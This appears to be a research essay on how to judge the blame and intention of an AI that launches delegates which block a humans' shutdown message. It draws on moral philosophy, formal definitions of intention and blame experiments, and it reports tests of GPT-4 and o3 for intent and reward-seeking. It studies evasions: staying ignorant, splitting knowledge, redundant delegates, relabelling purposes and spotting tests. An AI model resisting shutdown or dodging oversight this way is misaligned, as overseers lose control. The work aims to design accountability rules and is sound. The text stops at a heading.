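A creator might avoid foreseeing an outcome by never testing its delegates. Holly Smith's "Culpable Ignorance" (1983) describes a doctor who harms a baby's eyesight with too much oxygen after not reading a journal that would have explained the danger. Smith calls the failure to read a *benighting act*, because it leaves the doctor unaware that giving so much oxygen is wrong. Philosophers who accept *tracing* hold that an agent can be to blame for an act done in ignorance if the ignorance results from an earlier fault.

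Manuel Vargas questions how widely this applies in "The Trouble with Tracing" (2005). One of his examples is Jeff, a manager who is callous when he lays off employees. Jeff deliberately made himself unpleasant at fifteen, hoping to be more popular with girls, and could hardly have foreseen the layoffs. Gideon Rosen argues in "Skepticism About Moral Responsibility" (2004) that ignorance excuses an agent unless it results from something the agent did while knowing it was wrong, and that we can seldom be confident that it does. Under Rosen's condition, an AI that never thought of skipping a test as wrong would always have an excuse.

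Judging the whole plan avoids some of this difficulty, because the decision not to test is part of the plan. Suppose 30% of delegates of a certain kind would block the message, and a test costing 1% of *N* would identify them. Launching one untested then has a blameworthiness of 0.3 × 0.99 = 0.297, compared with testing every delegate and discarding the dangerous ones. The judge doesn't need to know what the creator was thinking when it skipped the test. If the judge instead assigned the creator the beliefs that the test would have given it, blameworthiness would be close to 1 for a dangerous delegate and 0 for a safe one, so two creators that took the same gamble would be blamed differently because of luck.

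American law has a narrower rule. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court treated wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge when a defendant believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. An AI that forms no opinion about its delegates has no such belief, so a rule for creators needs the broader standard of what they should have believed.

Heitzig and Hiller consider a similar choice about climate change, in which humanity can either find out whether the Earth risks warming or cooling, or act without knowing. A creator would face the same problem if it had to run its delegates on one of two lines, and they would crowd out the message if they shared its line. If the creator can't find out which line the message is on, the worst-case measure gives 0 for guessing. If it could have checked but guessed instead, the measure gives 1, so it can't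 avoid blame by staying ignorant. The negligence measure is poorly suited to this purpose because it gives 0 even for a creator that could have checked. Skipping the check has no risk in this sense, because the creator could still guess correctly, and both guesses are then equally risky.

A creator can also split information among its delegates so that none of them foresees the result. It might tell one which line the message will use and another how much traffic there will be. When Baier and colleagues assess whether a group could have knowingly prevented an outcome, they pool what its members know. The same approach would stop a creator from hiding knowledge by dividing it among its delegates. For facts that the delegates discover after launch, the judge would ask whether the creator could have required them to report back.

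### Delegates that nobody can predict

Some delegates may be unpredictable however carefully the creator tests them, for example because they keep learning after launch. Suppose a creator can choose a delegate with a known 0.3 chance of blocking the message, a delegate whose behaviour is completely ambiguous, or no delegate at all. Guaranteed likelihood, one of Heitzig and Hiller's four measures, gives 0.3 for the known delegate and 0 for the ambiguous one, so the creator gets less blame for choosing the delegate it doesn't understand. The other three measures give 0.3 for the known delegate and 1 for the ambiguous one.

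Complete ambiguity is rare, and a creator can often give a range for each delegate's probability of failure. Tunctürk and colleagues estimate such a range for each agent and use these ranges to calculate one for the whole system. If each of twenty independent delegates has a probability between 0.01 and 0.1 of blocking the message, the probability that at least one blocks it is between 0.18 and 0.88.

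Charging the creator at the upper end gives it a reason to learn more. The charge drops to 0.46 if tests show that each delegate's probability is at most 0.03, and does not rise if they show that it is 0.1. But a creator launching harmless delegates of a new kind would face a high charge until it had tested them. The cost factor would reduce that charge if the work were valuable and testing were expensive.

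### Delegates of delegates

A creator may also foresee less when its delegates launch their own delegates. Suppose each new delegate has a 0.8 chance of adopting its launcher's aim of blocking the message, and a delegate that doesn't adopt the aim never passes it on. In a single line of descent, the chance that the fifth-generation delegate has the aim is 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. By the twentieth generation the chance is about 0.01, and the creator could reasonably say that it didn't expect that particular delegate to block anything.

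But if every delegate launches two more, and each adopts the aim independently, the chance that at least one member of the fifth generation has it is about 0.94, and it stays there however many generations follow. Each delegate with the aim produces an average of 1.6 others that share it, so the aim usually spreads faster than it disappears. If the chance of adopting it were 0.4, the average would be 0.8 and the aim would eventually die out. Its chance of surviving to the fifth generation would be 0.19.

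The creator may therefore be almost certain that some distant delegate will cause the outcome without knowing which one. But if the delegates are so alike that all those in a generation adopt the aim or drop it together, branching makes no difference, and the probability for the fifth generation is again 0.33.

The creator also decides whether its delegates may launch others. If it could have forbidden this without giving up much, the judge can compare its plan with one that stops at the first generation. In that case, the creator's inability to predict what the twentieth generation would do results from its own choice.

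## Outcomes the plan intended and outcomes it only foresaw

Suppose one creator launches its delegates to keep the shutdown message from arriving, while another launches them to finish its work early, knowing that their traffic will crowd out the message. If the message is equally likely to fail in both cases, and each creator would have had to give up equally much to prevent this, their plans have the same degree of blameworthiness under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, which leaves out intention. They define intention separately and do not settle how to combine it with blameworthiness.

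### Louis and the bomb

Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the act made no difference to that outcome. To test this, a judge supposes that the same outcome would occur whatever the agent did, and asks whether some other act would then be at least as good for the agent.

In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. For Louis, Rufus's death has a utility of 100 and jail has a utility of −200, and he doesn't care whether Sibella dies. The example doesn't give the probability of jail, but if it is 10%, planting the bomb has an expected utility of 100 − 20 = 80. If Rufus were going to die anyway, not planting it would have a utility of 100, which is more than 80, so Louis intends Rufus's death. If only Sibella were going to die anyway, not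 planting it would have a utility of 0, which is less than 80, so he doesn't intend hers.

Now suppose Louis wants both of them dead and each death is worth 50 to him. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and if Sibella were going to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. The simple test therefore implies that he intends neither death.

| Deaths that would happen anyway | Value of not planting, if Louis wants only Rufus dead | Value of not planting, if he wants both dead |
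|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Rufus's | 100 | 50 |
| Sibella's | 0 | 50 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

Planting the bomb is worth 80 in either case. If Louis wants both dead, not planting becomes at least as good only when the judge fixes both deaths. The repair is to let an outcome count as intended if it belongs to a larger set, or superset, that passes the test. In full, an agent intends to affect *O* by doing *a* if *O* is part of some set of outcomes *O*′ for which

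EU(*a*) ≤ max EU(*a*′, with *O*′ fixed as *a* would make it)

and no smaller part of *O*′ also meets this condition. EU is expected utility, and the maximum covers every alternative *a*′ in a *reference set*. The requirement about smaller parts protects the Louis who wants only Rufus dead. Fixing both deaths would also stop him from planting the bomb, but fixing Rufus's death is enough, so Sibella's doesn't count.

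A second step is to identify which result the agent wanted. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the operation fails and the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore count a result as intended only if it is the best for the agent among those the agent considered possible.

### The reference set

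Comparing an act with every alternative can hide part of an agent's purpose. Daniel, a philanthropist, values schools and clinics equally. One programme supports five schools and four clinics, another supports two schools and five clinics, and each has an overhead of 1. He chooses the first, which is worth 5 + 4 − 1 = 8. If he were going to get the five schools anyway, the second would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9. Guaranteeing the schools would therefore make him switch, while guaranteeing the four clinics would not, so the definition implies that he intends to support only schools. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, the definition correctly implies that he intends to support both.

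If the reference set is too small, the judge can also miss a motive. In another example, an agent can save George, or save Tom and Jim but ruin a pair of new shoes, and it saves George. If the judge compares this only with doing nothing, the agent counts as intending only to save George. If the judge adds saving Tom and Jim to the reference set, the agent also counts as intending to spare its shoes.

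### Two delegation plans

Suppose two creators can each launch five delegates that never fail. Setting up the launches subtracts 5 from a plan's value, the launches themselves subtract nothing more, and nothing else threatens the message. The first creator values a blocked message at 100 and values nothing else, while the second values finishing its work early at 100 and is indifferent to the message. Each plan is worth 95 to its creator and is certain to block the message.

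If the message were going to fail anyway, launching nothing would be worth 100 to the first creator, so that creator intends to block the message. Launching nothing would still be worth 0 to the second creator in that case. It would be worth 100 only if the work were going to finish early anyway, so the second creator intends early completion and merely foresees the lost message.

Many creators would have mixed motives. Suppose a third creator values early completion at 100 and a blocked message at 3, and subtracts 5 for the effort of set-up, so its plan is worth 98. If the judge fixes early completion, launching nothing is worth 100, which is more than the plan. This creator therefore doesn't intend to block the message, even though it welcomes the result. If it subtracted only 2 for set-up, the plan would be worth 101, and the judge would have to fix both outcomes to make launching nothing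 as good. The creator would then intend both. An AI that can copy itself with almost no effort will therefore usually intend any effect of its delegates that it values even slightly.

The reference set can reveal the third creator's motive even at the higher price. Suppose the creator's delegates could have worked just as fast on another line, at the same cost, without crowding out the message. That plan would have been worth 95. Fixing early completion leaves its value at 95, but fixing the blocked message raises it to 98, the same as the plan the creator chose. Relative to that alternative, the creator intended to block the message. A judge who suspects a disguised purpose should therefore add harmless ways of doing the same job to the reference set.

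### Why separate launches can seem innocent

The first creator clearly intends to block the message, but a judge who tests its launches one at a time won't find that intention. If the creator skips the fifth launch, the other four delegates still block the message, and the result is worth 95 either way. So skipping the launch is as good as making it even before the judge fixes any outcome, and the set of intended outcomes is empty. The same is true of each of the other launches.

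The same is true of the delegates. Suppose each one wants the message blocked but knows that the other four will succeed. None of them intends to affect the message by acting, because each knows its own act will make no difference. We can identify the intention to block the message only by testing the whole plan.

The problem depends on how the delegates' work combines. If all five are needed, skipping one launch leaves the creator with −5 and fixing the blocked message restores the value to 95, so each launch passes the test. Redundant delegates that may fail also pass if an extra one improves the odds enough to be worth launching. If each has a 0.5 chance of success, the fifth raises the plan's value from 88.75 to about 91.9. A creator can therefore hide its purpose from a launch-by-launch test by making its delegates reliable and building more than it needs.

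### Intention as a reason for choosing a policy

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention for an agent's whole policy. It keeps the superset, the requirement about smaller parts and the reference set, but fixes each outcome only in certain *settings*, meaning ways everything outside the agent's control could turn out.

Ward and colleagues made this change partly because an agent can have good reason to cause something other than the best possible result. Their example is a recommender system that earns a reward when a user watches its videos. The best result for the system is that the user falls asleep with the app running, but it cannot influence whether that happens. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's second step, the system intends the user to watch only in the case where the user falls asleep. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, it intentionally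 causes the watching only when its choice of videos made the difference. Similarly, a creator might prefer that its delegates destroy the message, though they usually delay it and only occasionally destroy it. Ward and colleagues' definition can count the delays as intended too.

The definition also counts the means to a goal as intended. In another of their examples, a robot that must fetch coffee resists attempts to switch it off first. It intends to prevent the shutdown even if it cares only about coffee, because it could skip the resistance if it were guaranteed to stay on. By the same reasoning, a creator that blocks the message to finish its work intends to block it. A creator whose delegates merely crowd the message out does not, because it would finish early whether or not the message arrived.

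Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world, so an agent never intentionally causes something that none of its policies could change. This is reasonable as an account of intentional causing, but it could give the creator back an excuse. Suppose an outsider would have blocked the message 90% of the time. For the first creator, launching nothing is worth 90 and the plan is worth 95, so the creator still has a reason to launch. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the creator intentionally causes the block only in the 10% of settings where the outsider would have failed. The first step of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition is the better basis for a charge, because under it the creator intends to affect the message whatever the outsider does.

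The creator might not know about the outsider. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which Jones poisons Smith, unaware that Black would otherwise have persuaded him to shoot Smith. If the judge is certain that Black would have succeeded, Jones's degree of blameworthiness is 0, but he still intended to kill Smith. A judge who considers intention can therefore blame a creator that would be excused on the probabilities alone.

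### Testing AI systems for intention

These definitions require the agent's utilities and beliefs, which nobody can observe directly in a language model. Ward and colleagues therefore also give a behavioural test, in which a tester guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that this test agrees with their definition if the agent makes the best choice under every such guarantee and departs from its default only when it gains from it.

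They tried the idea on GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin, which is evidence that it intended its first answer to get the user to seek help. When instructed to make a user say "banana", it stopped trying once the user had said the word but continued if the user said "apple".

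Another case shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. On a naive reading, the refusal implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But the added sentence also named C-4, which may have made the model recognise what it was translating or give more weight to avoiding harm.

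A tester could tell a creator that the message's line is already dead and see whether it still launches its delegates. But a capable model might recognise the test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which models recognised they were being tested and chose accordingly. Its method aims to reduce this risk by changing a model's beliefs through training instead of putting the information in the prompt. Two copies of a model are fine-tuned on synthetic documents that imply opposite things about what its grader, the process that scores its outputs, rewards. The more the copies' behaviour differs in the direction of those beliefs, the more that behaviour depends on what the model believes the grader rewards.

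They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The model could finish one task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A tester could similarly train one copy of a creator to believe that its delegates will crowd out the message and another to believe that they won't. If the first copy launches more delegates than the second, blocking the message is probably one of its reasons for launching them.

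Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else. This difference hardly matters when charging a model with intending an outcome, because an outcome sought as a means is also intended.

Some systems may have no model of consequences for a judge to examine. *Model-free* agents learn which actions earn reward without learning to predict what those actions will do. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that they can still have intentions, because they have a reward function and often an estimate of future reward. But someone else must then do a causal analysis to work out which results are means and which are side effects. The judge could also examine the structure that such a creator built. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026)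 applies Ward and colleagues' idea to design, treating an outcome as intended if a system's architecture was chosen in order to cause it.

### Double effect

Moral philosophers have long disagreed over whether it matters that an agent intended a harm instead of merely foreseeing it. The *doctrine of double effect*, usually traced to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence, holds that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes a version by Joseph Mangan that permits an act with a good and a bad effect on four conditions:

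- The act is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
- The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
- There is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

The standard illustration compares two bomber pilots who will kill the same number of civilians. One kills them to break the enemy's morale, while the other bombs a military target and foresees that civilians nearby will die. On the usual view, only the second may proceed. But a death is not justified just because it is a side effect. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, and plausible versions of the doctrine of double effect also require agents to look for less harmful alternatives.

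Several researchers have written the doctrine as a rule for machines. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) proposes it for autonomous systems facing moral dilemmas. *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (2017) adds the condition that the agent would rather not have had to act at all. The third creator would fail this condition because it welcomed the lost message, even though it didn't intend it.

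Lindner and colleagues apply the doctrine of double effect to whole plans. A plan is permissible only if none of its actions is bad in itself, its goals include something good and nothing bad, no harm is a means to a goal, and the final state contains more good than bad. To test whether a harm is a means, a judge removes that harmful effect from some of the plan's actions and checks whether the plan still achieves its goal. If five delegates block a message so that their creator can finish its work, and any one of them would have been enough, the judge has to remove the effect from all five to see that the plan depended on it.

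Under this rule, a creator that wants the message blocked for its own sake has a bad goal, and one that blocks it to avoid interruption uses a bad means. A creator whose fast delegates merely crowd out the message may proceed if the benefit of finishing early exceeds the harm. But the rule doesn't require the creator to look for a less harmful plan, so it would permit this one even if another equally fast line were available.

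### How finely to describe the plan

An agent can often describe its purpose so narrowly that it doesn't include the harm. The first pilot could claim to want the civilians only to *seem* dead until the war ends. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Delaney, in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, describes it as the worry that what looks like an intended harm is, on closer examination, a neutral intended effect closely tied to a foreseen harm. A creator could claim that it wanted its processor to receive no interruption, and that the loss of the humans' message was a regrettable side effect.

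The formal definitions also have this problem, because what counts as intended depends on which variables the model uses. In the loop version of the trolley problem, an agent diverts a trolley onto a side track that rejoins the main one. The trolley will hit one person on the side track, which will stop it before it reaches five others. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the agent intends the collision but not the death if the model has a separate variable for each. If one variable covers both, the agent intends the death too. They suggest using one variable if the agent cannot imagine hitting the person without killing them.

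But merging variables can go too far. Suppose a creator's work finishes early because its delegates fill the line with data, and a judge uses one variable for both the full line and the lost message. In a model where traffic alone determines the finishing time, the creator then counts as intending to lose the message, although the loss was only a side effect. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett raised a similar dilemma for double effect. The first pilot's excuse works if descriptions are fine-grained, but under coarse descriptions the second pilot also intends to kill civilians.

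Pruss (2006), in *Plans and their Accomplishment*, tries to escape the dilemma by asking what an agent *accomplished*. In his example, a magnate offers billions for famine relief if you shoot the first mammal you see in his zoo, which turns out to be the zookeeper. You may have intended only to kill a mammal, but that death and the zookeeper's are the same event, so you accomplished the killing of a human. The second pilot accomplishes an explosion, but the civilians' deaths are effects of it and therefore separate events, so the pilot does not accomplish them.

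In one of Pruss's examples, a chief executive tells a subordinate to do whatever it takes to win a contract, and the subordinate bombs a competitor's offices. Pruss thinks the executive did not intend the bombing, even if she knew the subordinate would choose it, because her plan did not depend on the method. But she accomplished it through the subordinate and is responsible for it. Under the counterfactual definitions, if she knew, she also intended the bombing as a means, because she would have won the contract without giving the order if the bombing had been going to happen anyway. A creator that tells its delegates to keep it running by any method, knowing that they will block the message, is in the same position.

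Closely connected outcomes are not always identical, though. Pruss concedes that someone who pushes a bystander in front of a trolley accomplishes only the impact, which then causes the death. He suggests that the person acts wrongly by accomplishing a grave danger to an innocent person. Another proposal is that an agent who intends a result also intends whatever that result constitutes. Pruss (2020) rejects this because an agent can intend something under one description and not under another.

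Designers of a rule for AI can avoid some of this difficulty by deciding how to describe the outcome before any creator acts. Suppose the message would trigger an interruption. If the rule treats the message not arriving and the interruption being prevented as the same outcome, a creator can't redefine its purpose afterwards. The designers would still have to anticipate which outcomes are nearly equivalent.

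### Charging for intended and foreseen outcomes

If a judge blames creators only for outcomes they intended, every creator has a reason to find an innocent purpose for its plan. Even an honest creator could destroy a message it didn't care about and escape blame. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), also by Ashton, argues that algorithms are more likely to commit crimes as a side effect of pursuing a goal single-mindedly than by aiming at them, so the judge would leave much of the danger unblamed.

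Blaming a creator as much for outcomes it foresaw as for those it intended would be too harsh. A company that makes a rubella vaccine knows that a few patients will die of side effects, as Pruss notes, yet making the vaccine can be right. Nearly every delegate uses some shared resource and slightly raises the risk that something will fail, so a creator with a large but harmless workload could accumulate a lot of blame.

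Criminal law treats some side effects as intended. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) starts with the example of a man who bombs his own plane for the insurance money. He doesn't want the passengers to die, but he knows they almost certainly will. English juries may find intention in such a case if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant knew it.

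Ashton adds this *oblique intent* to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. An agent obliquely intends a side effect if its probability exceeds a threshold *C*, either overall or given that the agent's main aim succeeds. The second condition covers unreliable plans. If the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, the passengers will probably live, but they will die if the owner achieves his aim. Likewise, if a creator's delegates have a 20% chance of finishing early, and finishing early always crowds out the message, the creator obliquely intends the loss.

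Like the limits considered earlier, the threshold has to apply to the whole plan, not to each delegate. Even then, creators can plan to stay just below it. If each delegate has an independent 0.1 chance of crowding out the message and *C* = 0.95, a creator crosses the threshold with 29 delegates but not with 28, when the chance that at least one crowds out the message is 0.948.

The Model Penal Code has four levels of fault: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. A finer scale would charge an intended outcome in full and a foreseen one at the plan's degree of blameworthiness, which rises with the outcome's probability and falls with the burden of avoiding the harm. The table compares this graded rule with the others, using *C* = 0.95 for near-certainty. In the column for equal treatment, the charge is the increase in probability.

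| Plan | Intended only | Foreseen treated equally | Intended or nearly certain | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built to block the message, always works | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Built to block the message, works 2% of the time | 1 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| Built for speed, message certain to be lost, avoiding this costs 40% of *N* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Built for speed, message certain to be lost, equally fast line available | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
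| Built for speed, 30% chance of loss, avoiding this costs 40% of *N* | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.18 |

In the second row, a deliberate attempt counts in full even if it is unlikely to succeed, because low odds do not make it less deliberate. A rule against resisting shutdown should cover such attempts, but it would barely cover them if it were based only on probability.

A creator also gains less from relabelling a plan under the graded rule. If it passes off a reliable blocking plan as a plan for speed, its charge under the first rule drops from 1 to 0. Under the graded rule, the charge drops only if giving up the plan would have sacrificed something the judge accepts as valuable, and it stays at 1 if an equally fast line was available. Relabelling lowers the charge much more for a plan that is unlikely to succeed, from 1 to 0.02 or less, so evidence of intention matters most for such plans.

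The opposite mistake, a false finding of intention, is also serious because it would raise the charge in the last row from 0.18 to 1. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes a method that can leave intention undecided. It computes an "intention quotient" and a measure of agency from a record of what an agent did. If the agency is too low, or the quotient falls between two thresholds, the method generates similar scenarios and analyses them too, until it has enough evidence or reaches a set limit. If it reaches the limit without a result, a judge could charge the creator for the outcome as foreseen.

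## How people blame those who act through others

Researchers usually check definitions of blame against intuitions, often their own, about invented cases. Experiments can show whether many other people judge the same way. For a creator of delegates, it matters most whether people judge each act separately.

### Counting triangles

*Spreading the blame* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2010) reports the first experimental test of Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. Each of 69 participants joined a team with three computer players. In each of ten rounds, participants had 12 seconds to count the triangles in a complicated diagram. They then saw everyone's answers and whether the team had won, and rated each player's responsibility for the result from 0 to 10.

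The researchers assigned each participant to one of three rules. Under the first, the team lost if its members' errors added up to more than 6. Under the second, it lost if even one player was off by more than 2, as with redundant delegates. Under the third, it lost only if all four players missed the exact answer, as with divided delegates.

Suppose a team lost under the second rule because John was off by 4 and Toby by 3, while Kathy was off by 1 and Mark by 2. The but-for test gives everyone 0, because the team would still have lost if only John's or only Toby's answer had been corrected. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives John and Toby 1/2 each, or 5 on the ten-point scale, and Kathy and Mark 0. A third model sets each person's responsibility equal to the size of their error, which gives John 4, Toby 3, Kathy 1 and Mark 2.

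Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted the ratings best. Its median correlation with a participant's ratings was 0.61, compared with 0.46 for the but-for test and 0.42 for matching. It best fit the ratings of 52 participants, and matching best fit those of the other 17. Even so, participants tended to blame a player more for a larger error when a smaller one would also have lost the round.

A simpler explanation for part of this result is that people may divide a fixed amount of blame among the players who failed. In *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) describe their earlier experiment that distinguishes the two explanations. A team of four won only if C, D and at least one of A and B succeeded. In one case everyone but C failed, and in another everyone but B failed. Three players would share the blame in either case, but under Chockler and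 Halpern's measure, A's responsibility is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second, where B's success made A's unnecessary. Participants blamed A more in the first case. Lagnado and colleagues also think the evidence suggests that people will hold several agents fully responsible for one outcome. If so, the efficiency axiom behind the Shapley value doesn't describe ordinary judgment.

### Critical and pivotal contributions

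The same measure did much worse when Lagnado and colleagues varied how important a player seemed before the challenge began. Forty people recruited online rated how *critical* player A was to a team challenge, then saw the results and rated how responsible A was for them. A simple rule predicted the criticality ratings well, with a correlation of 0.97. It gives a criticality of 1 to a player whose success is necessary and divides the 1 equally among players who can replace one another.

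Criticality is separate from *pivotality*, which is how close a player came to making the difference after the fact. Lagnado and colleagues measured pivotality by Chockler and Halpern's 1/(*k*+1). The two come apart when all four members of a team fail:

| Challenge | Delegates in the same position | Pivotality of each | Criticality of each | Responsibility people gave A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four had to succeed | Redundant | 1/4 | 1 | Higher |
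| One success was enough | Divided | 1 | 1/4 | Lower |

We get the second column by counting each delegate that holds back as a success. Redundant delegates must all hold back for the message to arrive, but only one divided delegate has to. If people judged delegates as they judged these contestants, they would blame each redundant delegate more than each divided one, which is the opposite of Chockler and Halpern's ranking.

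Pivotality still affected the ratings. When A failed in challenges with the same structure, A's average responsibility rating was 48 out of 100 when two other results had to change before A was pivotal, 58 when one did, and 82 and 90 in two cases where none did. But when pivotality was constant at 1/2, the average was 25 if A had been one of three interchangeable players and 66 if the team had needed A. The best model was a weighted sum of pivotality and criticality. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.90 with the ratings, compared with 0.77 for pivotality alone and 0.67 for criticality alone.

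Combining criticality with pivotality would limit what a creator gains from adding redundant delegates. If criticality has weight *w* and pivotality has weight 1 − *w*, each of *n* redundant delegates scores *w* + (1 − *w*)/*n*, apart from a constant. This score never falls below *w*, whereas under Chockler and Halpern's measure alone it falls towards 0 as *n* grows.

None of these players built the team or chose how its members' work would combine. Lagnado and colleagues also leave hierarchies, such as managers and their employees, to later research. The evidence on how people judge someone who chooses to act through another agent comes from experimental economics.

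### Punishing someone who delegates

*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) used a version of the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money and the recipients have no say. In groups of four, the dictator could divide 20 points equally, or unfairly, with 9 each for the dictator and a second player and 1 each for two receivers. The dictator could also hand the decision to the second player, who then had to choose between the same two divisions. Afterwards, one receiver could pay a point to take up to seven points from the other players. Both receivers had to state in advance what they would do in every situation.

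In the main version, with 144 participants, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from a dictator who chose the unfair division directly. If the dictator delegated and the second player chose the unfair division, receivers took only 1.31 from the dictator and 3.96 from the second player. In another version, the dictator could delegate only to a die, which everyone knew would pick the unfair division with probability 0.4.

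| What happened | Points taken from the dictator | Points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| Main version: dictator chose unfairly | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Main version: second player chose unfairly | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Main version: second player chose fairly | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Die version: dictator chose unfairly | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| Die version: die came up unfair | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| Die version: die came up fair | 0.56 | 0.27 |

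Receivers punished the pair by about the same total whoever chose the unfair division, with 5.02 points when the dictator did and 5.27 when the second player did. Delegating changed how they split the punishment between the two. Receivers seem to have judged the pair as a group and then split the punishment in favour of whoever delegated, but the budget of seven points may have encouraged this. When the dictator chose unfairly, 29 of 71 receivers spent all seven points on the dictator and had none left for anyone else. Participants in the triangle game had no such limit and could give every player a 10.

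Compared with dividing the points fairly, delegating raised the probability of an unfair division from 0 to 0.4, because 40% of the second players who got to decide chose it. Choosing it directly raised the probability to 1. Someone judging the whole plan, and ignoring what the dictator would have given up by being fair, would therefore take 0.4 × 4.27 ≈ 1.7 points from a dictator who delegated, whatever the second player then did. Receivers took only 0.7 on average, and the amount depended heavily on the result. For the die, the corresponding figure is 0.4 × 4.64 ≈ 1.9, and receivers took 1.5 on average. So the average punishment was fairly close to a plan-level judgment when the delegate was a die, but far below it when the delegate could choose.

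### A measure that fits the punishments

Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure of responsibility to explain this pattern. It starts with how likely an observer would think the bad outcome is, given how people usually behave. Each player's responsibility is the amount by which they raised that probability, divided by the sum of all the players' increases. If the outcome doesn't happen, nobody is responsible.

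The researchers asked a separate group of 32 people to guess how players had behaved. On average, they guessed that 49% of dictators delegated, that 38% of the dictators who didn't delegate chose the unfair division, and that 34% of second players chose it. From these averages, the probability of an unfair division is 0.51 × 0.38 + 0.49 × 0.34 ≈ 0.36 before the dictator acts. Delegating lowers it slightly, to 0.34, so the second player bears all the responsibility. Calculating responsibility from each person's own guesses and then averaging the results gives the dictator 0.02 and the second player 0.98.

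This measure explained 42% of the variation in punishment, compared with 21% for a measure based only on the outcome and 29% for one based on how unkind each action was, judged before its outcome was known. The main version of the unkindness measure is the same as the first factor in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, the rise in probability over the best alternative. The comparison therefore counts against plan-level blameworthiness as a description of how people punish.

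Adopting the better predictor as a rule would be a mistake, because creators would become less responsible as their misconduct became more common. Suppose a creator launches a delegate that blocks the message with probability 0.9, and nothing else could block it. If observers expect half of all creators to do this, the probability of blocking starts at 0.45. The launch adds 0.45 and the delegate's act adds 0.10, so the creator has 82% of the responsibility. If observers expect 95% of creators to do it, the probability starts at 0.855, the launch adds only 0.045, and the creator's share drops to 31%.

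The measure assigns more responsibility to creators whose delegates are completely reliable. If the delegate is certain to block the message, its act adds nothing and the creator bears all the responsibility, provided observers weren't already certain of the launch. The dictators benefited from doubt about what the second player would do.

### When the delegate has no real choice

Receivers may have had a good reason to go easier on a dictator who delegated, because the second player could still have been fair. Other experiments remove that reason. Bartling and Fischbacher describe one by Coffman (2011) in which a dictator could deprive a recipient of $10 by taking it from an intermediary, who then had nothing to share. An observer, who could punish only the dictator, punished this less than keeping the money directly. In *Delegating to a Powerless Intermediary*, delegating also ruled out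 a fair outcome. Dictators who acted selfishly through the intermediary still received less punishment and earned more than those who did so directly, while the intermediary received more punishment.

In these cases, a plan-level measure assigns the dictator the same blame with or without the intermediary, since the recipient's loss is equally certain. Observers may treat indirectness as a sign of reluctance or focus on the person closest to the harm. Neither would be a good reason to blame a creator less when it uses delegates that it knows will do what it wants.

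Being first in a chain doesn't seem to attract extra blame either. In *Blame and Praise*, Anselm, Bhatia and colleagues (2022) had five voters choose in turn between a fair and an unfair division, and the majority choice took effect. Recipients saw the full sequence of votes and, depending on the version of the experiment, could punish the voters, reward them, or do both. Each version had 30 voters and 30 recipients. Recipients punished those who voted for the unfair division, especially if the result was still open, and most of all whoever cast the third unfair vote, which settled the result. They did not punish the first unfair voter more for going first.

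If four voters choose the unfair division, Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each of them a responsibility of 1/2 in a model that ignores the order of voting, so it doesn't capture the extra blame for the deciding vote. People also differed in ways the average doesn't show. Anselm and colleagues found one group that barely punished or rewarded anyone, one that focused on the deciding voter, and one that responded mainly to how each person had voted. In the version with punishment only, a few people focused on the first voter. But the first voter is a poor stand-in for a creator of delegates, because the first voter didn't choose the later voters or give them their task.

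### Delegating to avoid blame

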